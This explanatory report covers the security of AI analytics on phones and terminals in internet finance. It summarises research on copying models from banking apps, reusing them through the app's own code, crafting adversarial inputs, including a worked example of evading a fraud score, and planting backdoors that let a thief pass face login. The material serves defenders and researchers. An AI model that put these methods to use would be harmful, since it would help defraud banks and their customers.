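# Security risks of AI analytics on edge devices in internet finance

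## What runs at the edge in internet finance, and who can attack it

Internet finance is the delivery of payment, lending, banking and investment services through apps and websites. Companies that provide these services use machine-learning models to read bank cards and identity documents, confirm that a new customer is a living person, recommend products and catch fraud. Traditionally, an app sent its data to a server in a data centre for analysis. Some of that analysis now happens on edge devices, which are machines that process data near the customer. Most are phones, but they also include payment terminals, cash machines and branch servers. Processing data there can be faster and sends less personal data across the network. However, it also puts the model and the customer's data on hardware that the institution does not fully control, and that sometimes belongs to the person being checked.

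An AI model is a long calculation. Its structure fixes the order of the operations, and its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine what it computes. Developers store both in a model file. According to *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for AI in mobile apps, the file on a phone also specifies the inputs the model accepts and the form of its outputs, and it can include label lists or vocabularies. Anyone with a readable copy therefore has more or less everything needed to run the model elsewhere.

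Inference means running a trained model on new input to get a result. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, defines edge inference as inference on an edge device or edge server that produces its result without contacting the cloud. Devices can also help train models. In federated learning, many devices or institutions train one model together by sharing model updates instead of raw data. Each participant uses its own records to compute a gradient, the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce the model's error. A server then combines the participants' gradients, or the resulting weight changes, into the next version of the model. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) warn in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that these updates can still reveal private information.

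### One check, from the camera to the bank's server

A customer opening an account on a phone may have to record a short selfie video. The app uses it for liveness detection, which checks that a live person, and not a photo, mask or prerecorded video, is in front of the camera. This check goes through the same stages as in any app with a local model. Huang and colleagues describe these stages using a skin-cancer app as their example.

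First, the phone's operating system passes image frames from the camera to the app. The bank doesn't control the lighting or what the customer holds up to the lens. If the phone's software has been altered, the bank can't be sure that the frames came from the camera at all. Huang and colleagues divide this problem into ensuring that the captured data is trustworthy and keeping it unchanged until it reaches the model.

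Next the app prepares the image by resizing the frames and rescaling the pixel values into the numbers the model expects. The bank or its supplier wrote this code, but it runs on the customer's phone, where an attacker who controls the software can replace those numbers after the camera has captured a genuine image.

A software library called the runtime then loads the model file into memory and divides the arithmetic among the phone's main processor, graphics chip and AI accelerator. The bank no longer controls the file once it is on the customer's phone. Encrypting the stored file gives limited protection, because the weights must be decrypted in memory while the model runs. Unless the hardware isolates that memory, other software on a compromised phone may be able to read it.

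Finally, the model produces a score, and the app either compares it with a threshold itself or sends it to the bank. The bank's server is the first machine in the chain that the bank fully controls. If the server receives only the score, the bank has just a report that a check took place and gave that result. If it also receives the video, the bank can repeat the check but loses much of the privacy and speed that local processing was meant to provide.

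*Meet Trust Insights*, a 2026 Apple video for app developers, introduces a real payment check that works similarly but uses behaviour and sensor data instead of a camera image. The feature, part of iOS 27 on the iPhone, estimates whether somebody is coaching the user through a risky action, such as a transfer to someone posing as a relative's doctor. The payment app requests an evaluation and labels the action as a payment. The phone analyses interaction patterns, timing, context and basic sensor data, but never the content of photos, messages or mail. It discards the inputs immediately, and a single output value leaves the device. Apple may then combine that value with signals from the user's Apple Account and with velocity checks, which measure how quickly actions follow one another. The app receives one of three levels: unknown, medium or high.

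This hybrid of phone and cloud needs an internet connection and can take a couple of seconds. The institution decides how to respond, and its app or server may show a warning, delay the transfer or send it to a human reviewer. Apple advises against blocking a payment based on this signal alone.

The bank gives up more control here than in the selfie example because it supplies no model, sees no inputs and cannot rerun the calculation. It can request results from a current and an earlier version of Apple's model to compare them, and report confirmed frauds to Apple weeks or months later.

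### What runs on the device and what stays on the server

Where a check runs depends mostly on the evidence it needs. A picture of a card, an identity document or a face is already on the phone, so a model there can analyze it without a server. Signals about how somebody uses the device are also already there, but they can be either evaluated on the device or sent to the company, as two Apple products show. In its security overview for Apple Pay, Apple says that usage patterns, such as the share of time a phone is in motion and the approximate number of calls per week, may be sent to Apple to help decide whether the user can enable the service. On the older privacy page for Apple Pay Later, a lending product, Apple describes evaluating such patterns on the device itself to help identify fraud.

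Of the edge deployments in internet finance, phone makers have documented scam warnings best. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2025* (Kleidermacher, 2025) announced a pilot with the British banks Monzo, NatWest and Revolut. By December 2025, according to Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps*, the feature covered most major British banks, pilots were under way in Brazil and India, and a US pilot was starting with Cash App, JPMorganChase and others. The phone displays a warning when the user opens a participating financial app while sharing the screen and talking to a number outside the contact list. The user can end the call with one tap, but must wait 30 seconds to continue.

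These conditions look like a fixed rule that the phone could check without a trained model. Google's scam detection for text messages is closer to what people usually mean by AI analytics. It looks for suspicious patterns in a conversation, including impersonation of financial firms, and Kleidermacher states that all message processing stays on the phone. Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave* describes how Android queries a bank's installed app to check whether a call that appears to come from the bank is real. In October, *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported further message alerts and safeguards for calls and screen sharing.

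The benefit of these features is hard to judge. Google reports that the British pilot helped thousands of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money, but it gives no false-alarm rate or estimate of losses prevented. Apple's feature, which is even newer, shipped on 14 September 2026 and is off by default. Zahn notes in *Apple iOS 27* that Apple has published no list of the apps that use it, so a customer can turn it on and still not know whether their bank ever requests an assessment.

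The most detailed numbers on a deployment come from Alipay, the Chinese payment app. In *Put Teacher in Student's Shoes*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) shrank a language model from 407 megabytes to 1.91 by training a small model to imitate a large one, cutting less important entries from its vocabulary and storing each weight in 8 bits. The small model has been part of Alipay's recommendation system since January 2024. It runs on 8.4 million devices and handles 21 million requests a day, for instance to choose which coupons to show. Alipay also uses it to work out what customers want from the app's assistant. The deployment shows that a payment company can run a language model on millions of customers' phones, but none of these uses is fraud scoring, and a manipulated coupon recommendation would do limited harm.

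Much less public information is available about liveness detection, document reading and payment terminals. It is hard to find a bank that disclosed in 2025 or 2026 which parts of its identity check run on the phone and which run on a server.

Fraud scoring for transfers usually stays on servers, and an earlier system shows why. *TitAnt* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes how Ant Financial, Alipay's parent company, scored transfers in real time. When a customer started a transfer, the Alipay server sent a request to a separate model server, which fetched stored data about the users involved and computed a probability of fraud. If the probability was high, the model server alerted the Alipay server, which interrupted the transfer. The whole process could take no more than tens of milliseconds.

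A phone could have supplied some of the inputs, such as the customer's age or the city of the transfer, but not the record of who had paid whom. Cao and colleagues found that about 70% of fraudsters had committed fraud more than once, so several victims tend to connect to the same account. They built a network from 90 days of transfers and condensed each user's position in it into 32 numbers. They added those numbers to their best classifier and tested it on seven days in April 2017. Its F1 score, which balances the share of frauds caught against the share of alarms that were correct, rose by 1.4 to 5.9 percentage points. No single phone holds that network, and Ant could hardly have put it on phones without giving each customer a record of other people's payments. The system and its models are dated, but this reason for keeping fraud scoring on servers doesn't depend on their age.

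### Why institutions move analytics to the edge, and the security cost

Four common reasons for running AI analytics at the edge are delay, privacy, offline use and cost. The Alipay team gives the company's own figures for delay and cost, from 30-day periods of live operation.

The assistant's cloud version took about one second on average to recognise a request, but Alipay required less than 300 milliseconds. The phone version averaged 214 milliseconds but was less accurate. On Alipay's own test data, the small model averaged 82.8, slightly below the 84.7 of the large model it imitates. On public reading-comprehension tests, Wang and colleagues measured a larger gap, 50.0 against 72.1. Simple recognition tasks lose much less accuracy under this kind of compression than difficult ones. The more basic drawback is for security, because the institution has to distribute the model file to get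 this speed. Phones also have limited memory, computing power and battery, which leaves less room for heavy protection around the model than in a data centre.

Keeping data on the phone improves privacy because the data cannot be intercepted in transit or stolen from a central store, but it is then only as safe as the phone itself. The institution also has fewer records. Sen and Dasgupta list reduced central logging among the consequences of edge systems with intermittent connections. This matters in financial disputes because a bank cannot re-examine a selfie it never received.

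Offline use would matter most for a device such as a payment terminal in a shop with poor reception. However, a disconnected device can also keep working after someone has tampered with it, because the institution cannot verify its state or send it a fix until the connection returns. Some edge checks cannot run offline; Apple's feature, for example, requires an internet connection.

When Alipay moved language processing onto phones for its mini-programs, the small services that run inside the main app, the data sent over the network fell by 85% and spending on cloud computing by 40%. Maintenance costs offset some of that saving, because customers' phones differ in hardware, system version and how regularly they are updated, whereas a data centre has fairly uniform machines under one administrator. Sen and Dasgupta note that this variety complicates the management of security patches.

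### Four attacker profiles and five security goals

Whether any of these drawbacks is serious depends on who is attacking. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, distinguishes four kinds of attacker by the access they have. The paper was written with drones, health monitors and the energy grid in mind, so this report adds the last column of the table to apply the scheme to finance.

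| Profile | What the attacker can do | Who might be in this position in finance |
|---|---|---|
| Input and query access | Choose inputs and observe the outputs that the device exposes by design | Anybody who installs the app |
| Software control | Control an app, a driver or the operating system outside the trusted boundary | A criminal with malware on a victim's phone; an owner who alters their own phone |
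| Device capture | Read storage, use debug interfaces, measure power use or electromagnetic emissions, attempt limited fault injection | A phone's owner or thief; a dishonest merchant with a terminal |
| Laboratory access | Also open up chips and probe their circuits | A well-funded group with bought or stolen devices |

The trusted boundary in the second row is typically the edge of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the processor that the device's ordinary software cannot read or change. Fault injection means disturbing a chip, for example through its power supply, and so causing an error that an attacker can exploit.

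The rows are not a strict ranking of attacker capability. Attackers can trigger some fault attacks with software alone, so they may not need physical access to the device. A thief who has a phone, however, does not automatically control its TEE. Oesch and colleagues also insist that a security claim should state how many queries, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker is assumed to have. A claim that a system is "secure against device capture" means little without a stated limit on the attacker's time.

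Attackers commonly gain software control of devices in finance. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) describes RatHat, a program that criminals use without physical access to the victim's phone. It can navigate an infected phone while it steals bank logins, authentication codes and screen-lock PINs.

Against these attackers, Oesch and colleagues set five goals:

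- confidentiality: outsiders can read neither the model nor the keys that protect it;
- integrity: nobody can tamper with the model, its settings or the updates that the device receives;
- correct execution: the result that comes out is what the model really computes from the input that went in;
- robustness: the model withstands adversarial inputs, which are inputs changed slightly so that it gives a wrong answer, and its training data stays protected;
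- containment and recovery: when an attacker breaks into some devices, the defender can limit the damage to the others and restore them all to a sound state.

Meeting one goal does not ensure the others. A bank could keep its model's weights secret and still be deceived by a doctored image. It could also verify that every phone runs the official model even though that model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The paper assumes an honest model owner and release process in its main capture scenario, and treats a compromised supplier or a stolen signing key as separate cases.

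### The attacker who owns the phone

An attacker in payments or lending does not need to capture a device, because the attacker may be the person who holds the phone. That person may be a fraudster who bought it for the purpose, or an ordinary customer who wants a loan they would not qualify for honestly. They already control the inputs, and they can also install altered software, take their time reading the phone's storage, and try again after each failure, at least until the bank's server detects the attempts.

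An attacker's motive changes which of the five goals matters most. Copying a model violates its confidentiality. But an attacker who wants to open an account in a stranger's name needs only one wrong result, and may find it easier to change the score after the model has produced it than to learn anything about the model. This attacker needs to defeat correct execution from input to output, and the secrecy of the weights is at most an obstacle. Laboratory work on a single phone would rarely be worth the cost for one fraudulent loan, but it could be if every customer's phone carries the same model file and the result works on all of them.

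An audit of 2,686 apps by the security company Ostorlab found that over 35% of Android banking apps have biometric logins that can be bypassed (Udinmwen, 2026). The audit looked at app security in general and did not test liveness models, but a liveness score computed on the phone reaches the bank through the same sort of app.

Scam warnings differ in that the customer and the bank both want them to work. The attacker is a third person on the telephone, who may try to talk the customer into switching the protection off. Apple allows for this. Zahn reports that changes to the setting can take up to 24 hours to take effect, so turning it off during a call has no immediate effect. The delay does not stop a fraudster who uses their own phone and never turns the feature on. Apple tells developers never to treat an unknown or missing value as low risk. This is sound advice but awkward to follow,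 because while the feature remains off by default, a great many honest customers will have no value either.

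## Copying a model from a device, and what the copy allows

A bank that ships a model inside its app gives the model file to everyone who installs the app, including people who want to defraud the bank. The file is usually encrypted, but encryption protects it only in storage. Ordinary software can't run the model on encrypted weights, so the app has to decrypt them into memory, which leaves a readable copy on a machine that the attacker may own.

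Cryptographers have methods for calculating with numbers that stay encrypted, but Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction*, describe them as far from practical for real applications. The decryption key is another weak point because the app needs it on the phone. Some developers have shipped the key, or the licence that unlocks the model, in the same package as the model.

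Encryption is still worth having because it stops people from collecting models in bulk simply by downloading apps, and it adds almost no delay. Nayan and colleagues decrypted a one-megabyte file in 0.02 seconds on a Pixel 6 phone. Encryption does much less against someone who targets one particular app and has time to watch it run.

### Models in app packages and in memory

Later work on this problem builds on a six-year-old count of models in Android apps. In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020, presented at USENIX Security 2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found models in 1,468 of them. In 41% of these 1,468 apps, the models had no protection, so anyone who downloaded and unpacked the app had a usable file. The researchers counted a model as protected if its bytes looked almost perfectly random, as encrypted data usually does.

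About 3% of finance apps (82 of 2,649) contained models, the same share as among apps in general. But Sun and colleagues counted more than 100 apps that used local models for banking or loan services, so app-store categories understate this use. They also found liveness detection in 872 apps and bank-card recognition in 299. They inferred these functions from the apps' software libraries, and suppliers often bundle several functions into one library, so some of the apps may never have used them.

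The most common encrypted model was a liveness model from SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, which was in 81 apps. An attacker who recovers it from the least secure of those apps also has the model that the other 80 use.

Sun and colleagues then tried to recover encrypted models from the memory of their own phones. They report a 66% success rate, although their counts, 18 of 29, come to 62%. The 29 include only the cases in which they could get the model to run. They could not do so for many of the lending and banking apps because these first required a local bank account, which would hardly stop a local fraudster.

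Extra layers of encryption did not prevent copying. One lending app encrypted the parts of its identity-card model separately, packed them into one file and encrypted that file again, but it had to decrypt every layer before it could read a card. The researchers found the decrypted parts in memory. Most of the apps whose models were copied also left the decrypted model in memory until they freed the space, which gave an attacker plenty of time to copy it.

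Developers do not appear to have become more careful. Nayan and colleagues later repeated the package test on about 210,000 Android apps published from 2020 onwards. They could read 34% of roughly 3,000 distinct models without decrypting anything, and that share rose over the period.

More elaborate attacks were much less successful. The memory method from the 2020 study was tried on ten encrypted models and did not recover a complete, useful copy of any of them. Some apps resisted monitoring, some never ran the model, and the banking apps again asked for a local account. A tool that infers a model's structure from memory traffic worked on its developers' test models but not on models from real apps. A toolkit for imitating models through queries reached 92% to 94% accuracy in its original set-up, but could not load any of the eight real models that were in the right format.

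Most of these failures came from incompatible file formats, missing logs or outdated hardware, and the team allowed at most a week to get each research project working, so the failures do not show that the models were safe. They do show that published attack software rarely works on a real app without changes. An attacker who expects to open hundreds of false accounts can justify the work of making those changes, and needs them to work on only one app.

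In a small trial reported in *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the 2020 memory method failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Sometimes it captured a file without the description of the model's inputs and outputs, and sometimes the app decrypted the model in a way the method did not recognise. In the 2026 survey of mobile AI, Huang and colleagues conclude that many published attacks depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy a model, and that existing defences give only partial protection.

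### Using a model through its own app

An attacker can get a model's outputs without extracting its weights from the app. The app already contains working code that decrypts the model, prepares an input and runs the calculation, so the attacker only needs a way to call that code with their own inputs.

Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) automated this approach in *DeMistify*. Their software searches an app for the few functions that the rest of the app uses to reach the model, works out the order in which the app calls them, and then calls them with new inputs. They tested it on 1,511 popular Android apps with local models and got correct results from 1,250 (83%).

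The worked example is a finance app with more than 100,000 installs that lets customers log in with their face. Before it loads the model, the app checks that it holds a valid licence from the model's supplier. The attacker gets past this check by starting the app's own loading routine, which carries out the check and passes it.

Obfuscation, here meaning renaming parts of the program to make it harder to understand, did not help either. Ren and colleagues succeeded with 88% of the obfuscated apps and 76% of the others. Encrypted models were harder to attack, but the attack still worked in 38 of 85 apps that had them. Like reading memory, reuse gets around encryption because the app has to decrypt the model to use it.

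Reuse also makes it easier to imitate a model. In an imitation attack, the attacker sends the model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a substitute to give the same answers. A bank can defend a model on its own server by limiting the number of queries per customer, but it can't limit queries to a model on the attacker's phone unless the app reports each use and the attacker leaves the reporting intact.

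To test how much unlimited queries help an attacker, Ren and colleagues took an app whose model estimates whether a person in a photo is smiling. They trained substitutes on the model's outputs for between 3,000 and 24,000 photos, designed adversarial inputs against each substitute, and tried them on the original. The success rate rose from 11% with the smallest set of outputs to 42% with the largest. This is one model with a simple task, but the increase is expected, since a substitute trained on more outputs should resemble the original more closely.

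Nayan and colleagues doubt that copying a model by querying it is practical on small devices. Even an efficient attack may need 10,000 queries, which noticeably increases power use, and a defender might detect this and cut the attacker off. This objection is reasonable when the attacker is using someone else's device, but in finance the attacker often owns the phone and can keep it plugged in while the queries run.

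Having a bank's app show only "accepted" or "try again", to give an imitator less information, does little against reuse because the attacker receives the model's output before the app simplifies it. In 90% of the apps that Ren and colleagues could reuse, that output contained detailed numbers.

### Power use and radio emissions

A chip's power use and radio emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is processing. An attacker who holds the device can feed it known inputs, record these signals over many runs, and test which weights would explain them. Nayan and colleagues describe laboratory attacks that recovered a model's structure and weights this way, some from timing and radio emissions and others from power use.

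Physical measurement is slow, needs equipment, and does not scale to thousands of apps. An attacker has little reason to use it on a phone that keeps a readable model in ordinary memory. It becomes attractive when a device blocks easier attacks, for example by running the model in a TEE, or when a dishonest merchant has a payment terminal to themselves for weeks. Many software versions of these attacks instead require the attacker's program to run alongside the model or share memory with it.

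Defences exist, but they add a lot of overhead. With masking, the chip works on randomly chosen pieces of each secret number, and a recording of one piece reveals nothing about the number. According to Oesch and colleagues, one masked design increased a combined measure of chip area and running time by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4. Shuffling the order of the calculations adds less overhead, but later researchers recovered the shuffled order from the same kind of measurements. Nayan and colleagues knew of no commercial defence against this class of attack.

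### From a copy to an adversarial input

A competitor can put a copied model in another app and avoid the licence fee. At the time of the 2020 study, Face++, another Chinese supplier, charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline. Someone interested in the bank's customers can use a copy for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A fraudster would mainly use a copy to design adversarial inputs and test them until one works, without the bank seeing the failed attempts.

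The method uses a gradient, as training does, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how to change the input so that the model's error rises. The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer, and L is the model's error. The gradient, ∇ₓ L, describes how the error changes as each number in the input changes. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and ε sets how far every number moves. The result, x′, is the adversarial input. The attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the gradient exactly, and a copy of the model provides them.

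Suppose a very simple fraud model looks at three features of a transfer, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- how large the amount is for this customer: 0.8;
- how new the recipient's account is: 0.9;
- how long the customer has used this phone: 0.3.

The model multiplies these by the weights 3, 2 and −2, adds the results and subtracts 3, which gives 0.6. It then converts this total, z, into a fraud probability of 65% using the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bank stops every transfer with a probability above 50%.

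The transfer is fraudulent, so the model's error rises when its score falls. Given the model's weights, the score falls if the amount and the newness of the account go down and the time on the phone goes up. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4. The total drops to −0.1, the probability falls to about 48%, and the transfer goes through.

Each feature changed by only 0.1, but all three changes pushed the total toward the wrong answer. Together they moved it by 0.1 times the combined size of the weights (3 + 2 + 2), or 0.7. A photo consists of many thousands of numbers instead of three, so changes too small for a person to notice can add up to a different answer.

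### How much a copy improves the attack

The most common format for models on phones does not allow gradients to be calculated, so having the file is not quite enough. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents REOM, a converter that turns such files back into a form that allows this. Existing converters handled 16 of 244 models from Google Play apps, and REOM handled 226.

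Zhou and colleagues then compared two attackers on nine image classifiers for tasks such as identifying birds, fruit or skin cancer. One attacker had a converted copy of the target model, which made the attack white-box. The other found a similar public model and trained it further to use as a substitute. In the comparison Zhou and colleagues emphasise, the attacker with the copy succeeded on 89.03% of images and the attacker with the substitute on 10.23%.

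Those two numbers come from a single classifier and from changes of different sizes. The attacker with the substitute made changes a hundred times larger than the 0.01 that the attacker with the copy needed. For a fairer comparison, the table draws on the paper's full results. It gives success rates for an attack that repeats the one-step method many times with small steps, counting any wrong answer as a success.

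| Size of change | Same classifier, with a copy | Same classifier, with a substitute | All nine, with a copy | All nine, with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 89% | 5% | 1% to 89% | 0% to 5% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 6% | 15% to 96% | 0% to 20% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 10% | 96% to 100% | 2% to 41% |

A copy helped the attacker against every classifier and at every size, usually by a lot. At the smallest size, the best of the nine results with a copy was 89%, but four of the others were below 3%. At the largest size, an attacker with a copy almost always succeeded. Forcing one particular wrong answer, which is closer to what an impostor needs, was harder, but an attacker with a copy could still do it for 72% to almost 100% of images at the largest size. An attacker with the substitute never did so for more than 11%.

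An attacker also has to know what the numbers going into the model mean. An app may crop, resize and rescale a photo before the model receives it, and the instructions for this are in the app's code, not the model file. In *Understanding Real-world Threats to Deep Learning Models in Android Apps*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters, using 245 distinct models gathered from 62,583 apps. Standard attack methods worked directly on only 16 of the models (6.53%). When the researchers added their own software, which mainly works out from an app's code how the app prepares inputs and reads outputs, the number rose to 116 (47.35%).

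A model counted as attacked if any of the methods tried on it worked, so a single attempt does not necessarily have a 47% chance of success. More importantly, most of the initial protection came from the attacker's ignorance of the app, and software could remove much of that protection in minutes per model.

Compression also appeared to give some protection. Many mobile models, including Alipay's language model, store each weight in 8 bits, and Deng and colleagues found that attack success rates against such models were 5% to 10% lower. They attribute this to the coarser weights partly hiding the gradient. The success rate of an attack that depends less on the gradient fell by only 1% to 2%, so a bank should not count on compression as a defence.

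### What these results mean for a liveness check

Of the 960 model files that Deng and colleagues found before removing duplicates, 55 were in finance apps, which used them mainly for face recognition. The image results are therefore relevant to identity checks, although they do not measure an attack on such a check. Sun and colleagues warned that a leaked liveness model would make it easier to get past the liveness check in every app that shares the model, but they did not build an input that fooled such a model.

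Zhou and colleagues changed the digital image directly, but a person taking a selfie would have to get the change through the camera, where lighting, movement and image processing can easily destroy something so small. An attacker can use a larger, more visible change instead. Deng and colleagues designed small patches to cover part of a face in an image, and five of the patched images hid the face from a face detector that they had found in 31 apps. They suggest that such a patch could work in the physical world, but hiding a face from a detector is of little use to an attacker who has to show a convincing face.

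An owner who controls the phone's software could instead bypass the camera and insert the altered image directly, but might find it simpler to replace the model's result.

### Why payment data is harder to change than a picture

An attacker can change almost any pixel in a photo slightly and still have a photo, but most features of a payment change only if the events they describe do. In the example above, the fraudster lowered the score by moving the amount from 0.8 to 0.7, which in practice means stealing less money. The recipient's account gets older only if the fraudster waits, and raising the time on the phone from 0.3 to 0.4 might take months of ordinary use.

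The features also have to be consistent with one another. A fraudster who splits one large transfer into three smaller ones lowers the amount of each, but raises the number of transfers in the past hour and leaves the daily total unchanged. The one-step formula doesn't account for these connections, so it could easily produce a payment larger than the total sent that day, which the bank could reject with simple arithmetic.

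A fraudster cannot directly set some of the features a model uses. One example is the fraudster's own position in the network of past transfers that Ant Financial's system used, which the fraudster cannot even calculate without other customers' payment records.

This makes the attack harder, but a stolen fraud model is still useful. The attacker can list payments that they could really make, score each one on the copy, and send only those that score as least suspicious, instead of following the gradient. They might find that a transfer of 900 passes where 1,000 does not, or that an account becomes much less suspicious after its second week. Testing this on the bank's server would require real payments, each of which could trigger an alarm. Loan applications are easier to adjust than payments, because applicants supply some of the information themselves and the lender may not check all of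 it.

The protection also depends on where the features are calculated. If the bank calculates them from its own records, the fraudster has to create a real history that produces the desired values. A fraudster who controls the phone can directly alter any features calculated there, leaving only the consistency checks as protection. Deng and colleagues attacked only image models, as did Zhou and colleagues in their comparison, so neither set of percentages can be used as an estimate for fraud scoring.

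### Obfuscation, per-device models and watermarks

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reviews 71 papers from 2019 to 2025. Half of the defences it covers address model theft, and none addresses adversarial inputs, although about a third of the attack papers deal with them. Developers can still train a model to resist adversarial inputs by including them in the training data. According to an earlier survey discussed in the review, this is workable even for microcontrollers. Such training would help a bank whether or not anyone had stolen a copy of its model.

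Obfuscation is applied before a theft and makes the model or the surrounding code harder to understand. Developers replace the names of a model's layers with meaningless strings, strip out other text, or convert the whole model into program code. This can slow an attacker considerably, and Deng and colleagues failed to extract 16 models that developers had converted into code. But the app must still be able to run the model, so an attacker can run it through the app without understanding it, which is why obfuscation did so little to stop Ren and colleagues.

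Another kind of disguise changes the weights but not the model's answers. In a common type of network, for example, a developer can double all the weights leading into an artificial neuron and halve those leading out. The developer can also reorder the neurons. Oesch and colleagues suggest that a device could change its weights in these ways every time it starts, or even for every calculation. An attacker who measures power use would find it harder to average many recordings, because the weights would keep changing. The technique doesn't protect against imitation or adversarial inputs, since the model still gives the same answer to every input.

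Varying the model across devices could limit the damage from a theft but would not prevent it. If every phone carries the same model, an adversarial input that works on one stolen copy will work on all of them. A bank could instead give customers different versions, trained from different starting points or on different selections of data, in the hope that an input designed for one version would fail on the others. Oesch and colleagues point out that models with different weights can still share weaknesses, because adversarial inputs often carry over between separately trained models. Nobody yet knows how well this approach would protect a large group of devices. Oesch and colleagues propose testing it by building attacks from one or more captured models, measuring how often they succeed on devices the attacker has not seen, and reporting how protection shrinks as the number of captured models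 grows.

Even if putting different versions of the model on different phones works, it would be awkward for a bank. The bank would have to test and update every version, and explain to customers why a selfie fails on one phone and passes on another. It also would not help against a fraudster who attacks the version on their own phone, and many account-opening frauds only require defeating that version.

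Hardware locking ties a model to a secret key in the device, so that a stolen copy should give wrong answers anywhere else. Researchers later recovered information about one such scheme's key from the model's structure, weights and answers to queries, without reading the key itself. A lock also doesn't stop a phone's owner from querying the model on the original phone, where it still works normally.

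Watermarks are another measure that helps only after a theft. The owner trains or edits the model to respond to a few secret inputs in a distinctive way, which is a harmless use of a backdoor. If a suspicious app later gives the same responses, the owner has evidence that it contains the stolen model. Developers often lack the expertise to add a watermark, so Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed THEMIS so that app stores could add one to a finished app without the training data. It worked on 327 of 403 real apps (81%), including a finance app that recognises cash.

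A shared watermark identifies the company that made the model. To find out which phone leaked it, the company would need to put a different mark in every copy, and the marks would have to survive attackers who compare several copies or train the model further. For a supplier such as SenseTime, which sells the same model to many companies, a watermark could be useful evidence in a licensing dispute. It would help a bank much less, because a fraudster who uses a stolen liveness model only to rehearse attacks at home never releases an app that anyone could test for the watermark.

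## Altering a model, its input or its output on the device

A fraudster with a stolen model can test an attack in private, but may not need to if they can also tamper with the check on the device. They can alter the model file, the input data, or the result before it reaches the bank. Most research concerns the model file, while the fraud cases that security companies describe mostly involve the input data.

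### A backdoor added to a finished model

*DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can add a backdoor to a finished model file without having the training data or understanding the model's weights. Attackers usually add a backdoor by corrupting the model's training, which someone with only the finished app cannot do.

They add two parts beside the original model. A trigger detector, which is a small model of its own, looks for a chosen object anywhere in the picture. A switch then selects the output. An ordinary program would use an "if" statement for this, but a neural network consists of arithmetic, so Li and colleagues built the switch from multiplication and addition:

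y = m · a + (1 − m) · b

Here b is the original model's output, a is an output the attacker fixed in advance, and y is the output the app receives. m is 1 if the detector finds the trigger and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a banking app logs customers in by comparing faces on the phone. Its model turns each selfie into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for two photos of the same person. The app stores the customer's embedding and accepts any selfie whose embedding is close enough to it. Real embeddings are much longer, but in this example the customer's is (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and a thief's is (0.7, 0.1, 0.5).

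The attacker runs a photo of the customer through a copy of the model and uses the resulting embedding, (0.2, 0.9, 0.4), as the vector a. If the thief looks into the camera without the trigger, m is 0, the output is (0.7, 0.1, 0.5), and the app refuses the login. If the thief holds up the trigger, m is 1, the output is exactly a, and the app lets the thief in. The customer has little reason to suspect anything, because the model gives its usual answers when the trigger is absent.

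A liveness check would not stop this thief, because the thief is a live person. A comparison on the bank's server would stop the thief if the server received the genuine picture. Even the embedding alone could reveal the attack, because this backdoor returns the same numbers every time, and two selfies almost never produce identical numbers.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a simple face-login app, which identified a person holding a handwritten sign as somebody else.

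### How well the added backdoor works

Li and colleagues needed only five photos of the trigger to train a detector, and they blended these into public images. They then asked 30 people to each take 12 indoor, outdoor and portrait photos, some with triggers and some without.

Their headline success rate of 93.5% is the detector's overall accuracy for its best trigger, an alert icon on a phone screen, and it includes photos in which the detector correctly found nothing. The detector caught 89.3% of the icons, 73.2% of the face masks and 58.1% of the handwritten letters. In portraits, which are closest to a selfie check, it caught 85.7%, 85.2% and 72.4% respectively. Any of these rates could be enough for an attacker who can try again at a different angle.

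The added parts slowed five well-known image models by less than 2 milliseconds. They also lowered the models' accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points, because the detector occasionally found a trigger that was not there.

Li and colleagues also put altered models into 116 Android apps from Google Play, and 54 of the apps (46.6%) accepted them and still ran normally. Seven of the 54 were in the store's finance category, including a payment app with more than 100 million downloads, a credit-card app and a bank's app. The researchers did not establish what each finance app used its model for, so the test does not show that a fraudster could have taken money through these apps.

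Of the 62 failures, 34 occurred because the app detected the repackaging, for instance by checking the developer's signature at startup. Most of the others occurred because the researchers' software did not support a file format or type of input, and a determined attacker could add that support.

### Backdoors in the weights

Anyone who inspects a model's structure can easily see an added branch. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, avoided this with a method they call BARWM. They convert the app's model into a trainable one, train the backdoor into its existing weights, and convert it back, leaving the structure unchanged. The trigger is a faint pattern that a separate network hides in the image, and it is different for every image.

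Wei and colleagues tested BARWM on 11 models from real apps, one of which recognised banknotes. Pictures with the hidden pattern produced the attacker's answer 96.4% of the time on average, and 99.8% of the time for the banknote model. Average accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 91.22% to 91.15%. The added-branch attack succeeded 83.9% of the time on the same 11 models and lowered average accuracy to 87.9%.

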